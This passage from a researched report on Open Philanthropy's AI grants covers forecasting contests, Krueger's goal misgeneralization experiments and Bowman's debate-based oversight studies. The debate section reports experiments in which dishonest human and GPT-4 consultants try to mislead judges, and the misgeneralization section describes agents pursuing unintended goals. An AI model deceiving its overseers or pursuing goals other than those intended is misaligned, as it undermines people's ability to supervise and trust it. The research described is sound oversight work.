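| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' advantage suggests that a lack of knowledge of the field was part of the problem on Hypermind too. Some of that advantage may have been due to timing, since Minerva appeared close to the deadline for the tournament's first forecasts and experts were more likely to have heard of it. Across all 38 questions that had resolved, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

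Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, written for Open Philanthropy, Prieto (2023) found no clear bias across 69 resolved questions. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reported a median forecast of 88 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, compared with an actual result of 81 percent. The safest conclusion from Hypermind is that forecasters in 2021 were far too confident that language models would improve slowly on exams.

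### Who paid for it

The best evidence that Open Philanthropy funded the contest is a comment under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). After another commenter wrote that Open Philanthropy probably didn't fund Steinhardt's forecasts, someone who is almost certainly Steinhardt replied, "My forecasts actually were funded by OP!" He guessed that the money mainly led him to use Hypermind instead of Good Judgment, a rival forecasting company. If he is right, the contest would probably have gone ahead without the funding.

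The other commenter had searched Open Philanthropy's grants for Steinhardt's name and found nothing that fitted. Steinhardt guessed this was because Open Philanthropy had paid Hypermind directly. The $147,180 contract fits that description and came five months before the contest opened, though Open Philanthropy's entry doesn't confirm the link. The six prize pools totaled $30,000, about a fifth of the contract. The rest may have gone on Hypermind's fees, or the contract may have covered other forecasts.

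Open Philanthropy's other AI contract with Hypermind, for $121,124, appears to have paid for the tournament that Prieto studied. The tournament had 111 questions and ran on both Hypermind and Metaculus.

### Yudkowsky's criticism

In the post that prompted Steinhardt's comment, Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked Open Philanthropy's judgement. He argued that its "timelines", its estimates of when AI would match or surpass people, had been much too long, and its estimates of the danger much too low. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation that Open Philanthropy has funded.

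Yudkowsky's main examples were two reports by Open Philanthropy staff. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra compared the computing power needed to train an AI with quantities from biology, such as the computation done by a human brain, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. Joe Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5 percent. Yudkowsky believed that views like these had controlled the funding. He asked for evidence that, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people with shorter timelines or greater fears had directed substantial money, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views.

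Some replies accepted part of the criticism. A former CHAI researcher agreed that "~30 year median timelines" fairly summarized Open Philanthropy's position in about 2020, but doubted that it had much effect on grants for technical research. He argued that people generally choose to prepare for AI arriving early because they can do the most about that case. He also recalled that someone at Open Philanthropy had once refused to tell him their opinion on a question for fear that grantees would adopt it.

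Another commenter, evidently Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw the funder's AI work from 2016 to 2022, said he had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 percent or more. He said this "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action" and that he had spent considerable time asking what to fund if only three, five or ten years remained. He now thinks such AI will more likely than not arrive by about 2031.

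Yudkowsky had also criticised effective altruists at Oxford, and the replies to that criticism damaged his case more. Toby Ord described a 2017 exercise in which eight researchers, most of them at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote down when they expected human-level AI. The middle estimate was 2034. Matthew Barnett argued that Cotra's date was still reasonable because her report was about AI that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, which is much harder than passing exams.

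Yudkowsky was not persuaded by the argument that Open Philanthropy had prepared for early AI without expecting it. He compared Open Philanthropy to a respected expert on a sinking ship who announces a 10 percent chance of trouble next week, and so makes the people shouting about lifeboats seem less credible. The replies are good evidence that short timelines influenced grants, but weaker evidence on whether Open Philanthropy ever promoted such views, which he had also asked about.

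In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers reported that the Hypermind forecasts Open Philanthropy had paid for had greatly underestimated AI progress, and that he had expected even slower progress himself. In *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, Steinhardt argued that because the forecasts had all erred in the same direction, people should also expect human-level AI sooner. Lifland warned against reading too much into a few data points, but said the MATH results had helped bring his own median forecast forward to about 2050. Steinhardt was an outside professor who published the results on his own blog, so the project is weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy's leaders believed. None of the contest's questions covered when AI would match people in general, so the results can't show that Cotra's date was wrong.

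Yudkowsky also suspected that forecasters tell a funder what it wants to hear. He cited superforecasters who, he said, gave AI a 1 percent chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025. A commenter pointed out that superforecasters had been much more sceptical about AI than Open Philanthropy was. Cotra's report projected that companies would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, while superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. If they had wanted to please the funder, they should have forecast faster progress. Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying he should give more weight to the possibility that their forecast was honest and terrible.

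### From forecasting AI to AI forecasters

Steinhardt's group also studied whether AI could do the forecasting. In 2022 it released Autocast, a benchmark of questions about future events, and models did much worse than people on it. Open Philanthropy later paid the Forecasting Research Institute to work with his lab on another benchmark, almost certainly ForecastBench, which the institute now runs.

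ForecastBench asks about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. It generates some questions automatically from public data, such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. Others come from prediction sites, including Metaculus and Polymarket, and often concern one-off events that require more judgement. Developers can give their models search tools or combine several models. A system joins the main ranking 50 days after it submits its forecasts, when enough of the answers are known.

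By the summer of 2026, AI had probably caught up with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. AI had matched the superforecasters on the data questions in May, and Cassi's system then became the first to outrank them on the questions from prediction sites.

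Hatch objected in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the superforecasters in the comparison made their predictions two years earlier and on completely different questions. Hatch writes for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for these differences becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

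People were still ahead of AI systems in the spring on questions that both had answered. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which draws on 11 analyses by Metaculus, found that the site's best forecasters had beaten the bots by a large margin in each of four quarterly tournaments, and still led individual bots in May. A comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that ForecastBench was putting AI systems at a disadvantage by comparing a single model with the median of a crowd. In the institute's own 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Cassi's system combines several models, so this objection applies less to its result.

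## What did the money for David Krueger at Cambridge and Sam Bowman at NYU pay for?

Krueger and Bowman were both starting new groups when Open Philanthropy began supporting their alignment research. Krueger had just joined the Cambridge faculty and needed students and machines. Bowman was an established language researcher at NYU when he founded an alignment group there in 2022. At almost the same time, he went to work at the AI company Anthropic.

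### Krueger's new group

The best account of what Krueger needed comes from another funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives donors' money to projects meant to benefit the distant future. In the fund's *May 2021* (2021), Adam Gleave explained its $200,000 grant to Krueger. Krueger was joining Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning Lab, which had few graphics processors, scattered across small servers and workstations. A student there told Gleave that the shortage limited the experiments people could run and wasted their time. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), whose team made the same grant, later added that none of the group's processors was state of the art.

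Krueger also needed money for students. His job offer came after many doctoral funding deadlines, and foreign students had few other ways to pay for a British doctorate. Unrestricted money let him make quick offers to applicants whom other universities were pressing for an answer. Gleave hoped the group would take students who already cared about safety but would otherwise join labs working on something else. He guessed that training in a safety lab would save each of them six months to a year of reading and orientation later.

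BERI may have eased the same shortages, for instance by renting processors, but Open Philanthropy doesn't say what the charity bought with its $140,050.

Krueger's largest published award came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, rather than from either of these funders. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists it as $1,000,000 for Krueger's group. The Long-Term Future Fund had arranged to get back the first $120,000 of anything the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Krueger. The awards from Tallinn and the Long-Term Future Fund were together worth between $1,080,000 and $1,200,000, depending on whether the $1 million includes that repayment.

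Open Philanthropy's published $390,050 is therefore about a quarter of what the three funders are known to have given. His share of the 2022 pooled award is unpublished, but an average share, about $690,000, would bring Open Philanthropy's total roughly level with that of the other two funders combined.

Open Philanthropy also funded students directly. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) lists two of Krueger's doctoral students, Lauro Langosco and Usman Anwar. Langosco worked on alignment and on how deep learning systems generalize. Anwar was interested in how people could communicate complicated preferences to AI agents. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, paid half of Anwar's fellowship. The eleven fellowships cost Open Philanthropy an average of about $167,000. By that rough measure, the two students' fellowships could have been worth as much to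 the group as the $250,000 grant to Cambridge.

Good Ventures doesn't name Krueger's "truthful and honest AI" project in the pooled award. The project was probably not the goal misgeneralization study, the best-documented work from Krueger's group, because the researchers posted the first version of that study a year before the award.

### The agent that ignored the coin

Goal misgeneralization happens when an AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Unlike in the reward hacking that Steinhardt and his colleagues studied, the reward is correct. The agent learns to pursue something that was correlated with the reward during training, and it scores badly when that correlation no longer holds.

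*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The researchers say that the work was funded by Open Philanthropy and the AI Safety Camp, a programme that had brought them together, but they don't say which Open Philanthropy grant they mean. The study is only partly a product of Krueger's lab, because he joined after the first version appeared. He proposed the formal definition and one of the experiments, and did much of the writing.

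Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The game generates new levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. The researchers trained the agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place.

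The agent still played well, dodging enemies and jumping over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The coin still had some effect, since the agent missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall. They made the wall passable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going. The agent consisted of an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. The actor and critic had therefore learned different wrong goals, even though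 both were trained on the same correct reward.

Three more experiments used mazes:

- An agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time.
- An agent rewarded for opening chests, in mazes where keys were scarce, went on collecting keys after they had become plentiful, although it could use only half of them.

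The yellow gem is the weakest of these examples. Nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered, so it is hard to call the agent's choice a mistake. The other two are more convincing because the agent gave up reward it could plainly have collected.

Calling any of this a wrong "goal" requires some way to tell a purposeful agent from a broken one. Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path, τ. Under one, the agent is pursuing some reward R. Under the other, it is a "device" d, which follows a fixed rule without aiming at anything. They add up the probability of the path under every possible goal and every possible rule, weighting each by how plausible it was beforehand, η:

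p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The behavior counts as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward in the new situation and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average. In a small grid, the method gave an agent that walked to where the target used to be a 99.99 percent probability of being goal-directed, and an agent that got stuck about 7 percent. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments, and it requires a sensible list of goals. Both would be serious obstacles for a language model.

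The problem was easy to reduce in CoinRun, where putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. It was harder to reduce in the maze, where the agent kept using location as a guide until the researchers placed the cheese at random within quite a large area near the corner.

These fixes worked because the researchers knew which coincidence to break, having created it themselves. Developers of a more general system may not know which of thousands of coincidences it has learned from. The experiments are strong evidence that a correct reward isn't enough to produce the intended goal, but they provide little evidence about how often this happens in systems that nobody has designed to fail.

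Krueger has since moved to the University of Montreal and taken up advocacy on AI risks. Open Philanthropy doesn't say whether any of the four-year Cambridge grant was transferred to Montreal.

### Bowman's group and the debate experiments

When Bowman began hiring for his group in May 2022, he said its first funding came from Open Philanthropy, for a project inspired by debate. His post announcing the NYU Alignment Research Group described a team of about a dozen researchers who planned to study how people could supervise AI on difficult problems, and whether a model's stated reasoning matches what it does. Bowman also told other researchers that Open Philanthropy was often willing to fund big projects in the area.

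Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which helps people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less informed person decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea in 2018. It depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, so that an honest debater usually wins.

Bowman's first test, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), used questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Hired writers read each story and wrote a short argument for either the right answer or a wrong one, with supporting quotations. Other people then had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. The quotations improved their accuracy, but adding the arguments did not. The paper names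 several funders, but not Open Philanthropy.

One possible reason was that the writers never answered each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 72.2 percent for those who also saw both rounds of argument, a difference that could be due to chance. In a comment under his post *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022), Bowman described this study as a quick way to find out whether longer debates on the same task were likely to work.

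The group tried longer debates anyway, with a different design. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) thank Open Philanthropy, Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and others for financial support to Bowman. They hired 12 undergraduates from NYU's debate team. The students and seven other people, mostly researchers on the project, took turns as debaters and judges.

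This time the judge couldn't read the story at all. Two debaters who had read it wrote up to 750 characters each per round, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software confirmed were genuine. The judge could ask questions, and after each round gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who finished 90 percent sure after two extra rounds would score about −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong. This is a proper scoring rule, like those used in forecasting contests.

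The researchers compared debate with what they called consultancy, in which the judge talks to one expert who has a 50 percent chance of arguing for the wrong answer. They also tried both formats with OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

| Experts | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% |
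| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% |

Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. GPT-4 was poor at deceiving judges, who chose the right answer more often when it argued for the wrong one (87 percent of the time) than when it argued for the right one (74 percent). This helps explain why debate had no advantage with GPT-4, because an opponent had less deception to expose. GPT-4 was also a weak debater that often repeated its quotations and seldom responded to the other side's points.

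The human result is encouraging but fairly fragile. The gap between debate and consultancy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates. The result also contradicts the two earlier studies less directly than you might think from the titles. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help people who can look at the story themselves, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed experts help more than one who may be lying, when the judge can't look at the story. The second question is closer to supervising an AI that knows far more than its user, but doing better than an expert who may be lying is a weak test of debate.

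Michael and colleagues suspected that debate would become more useful as AI debaters improved, and later work supports this. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became more accurate as the debaters grew stronger. In a one-round test, the judge saw one argument for each answer and was more accurate when the arguments came from models trained as debaters than from models trained as separate consultants. Neither side could reply to the other, so the benefit must have come from training the models to win debates.

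### GPQA and the missing dataset

Anyone could answer questions about a story after reading it, but supervising an advanced AI might mean judging answers that a person couldn't check even with all the information available. Rein, Bowman and six others built GPQA, released in 2023, partly so that researchers could experiment with this kind of supervision.

GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65 percent right, or 74 percent after discounting questions they later recognized as flawed. It reports that skilled people from outside the field got 34 percent, even though they could use the web and spent more than half an hour on average. Guessing would give 25 percent.

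Developers mostly use GPQA to compare AI models. They usually report scores on "Diamond", a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Each answer changes a score by about half a percentage point. GPT-4 scored 39 percent when GPQA came out. The best models were above 90 percent by the end of 2025, so little room was left to distinguish the leading models of 2026. GPQA is still suitable for its original purpose, because non-experts find the questions just as hard and a model that can answer them can serve as the expert.

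Bowman's $40,000 grant through BERI might have paid for the GPQA dataset, but Open Philanthropy doesn't name the dataset it funded. The grant's description fits the group's dataset of human debates equally well. On an older NYU page, Bowman mentioned Open Philanthropy money for data collection but didn't name a dataset either.

### Who ran the NYU group

The $40,000 would not have covered much in salaries. In 2023 the NYU Alignment Research Group's *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment* offered at least $90,000 a year to someone who would "lead or oversee" research projects. The group was better equipped than Krueger's, with access to more than 30 high-end processors "on a good day", though it shared them with other NYU researchers.

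Such staff seem to have led much of the daily work. Julian Michael, a research scientist, led development of the debate platform and did much of the analysis and writing. Salsabila Mahdi and David Rein were joint first authors with him, and Rein, who also worked at the AI company Cohere, developed the AI debaters and was first author on GPQA. Jackson Petty and Julien Dirani worked on both projects. Vishakh Padmakumar took part in the debates, while Betty Li Hou, Asa Cooper Stickland and Richard Yuanzhe Pang worked on GPQA. Michael now works on alignment at Meta, according to IQ.wiki's *Julian Michael*.

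Bowman kept advising research at NYU while at Anthropic but stopped taking new students. The debate work also continued at Anthropic, where *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes research based partly on an agenda "developed at NYU and Anthropic" and thanks Michael, Rein and Mahdi. Other researchers were still using the NYU group's work in May 2026, when *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cited both GPQA and the first negative result.

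Accounts conflict over who leads the group now. In July 2026 NYU (2026) named Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren as its leaders. Bowman says on his website that he led it "during 2022-24" and is on long-term leave from the university. MATS's *Sam Bowman* lists him as the head of a research group at Anthropic working on alignment and AI welfare, so He He and Ren probably run the NYU group in practice. He He also had her own share of the 2022 pooled award, so Open Philanthropy's support for the group's leaders went beyond its grants to Bowman.

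The group was still active in the summer of 2026, when Microsoft chose it to join an alliance of outside researchers who study AI safety and security. Microsoft gave the group $25,000 to spend as it liked, enough to pay a postdoc for just over three months at the 2023 rate.
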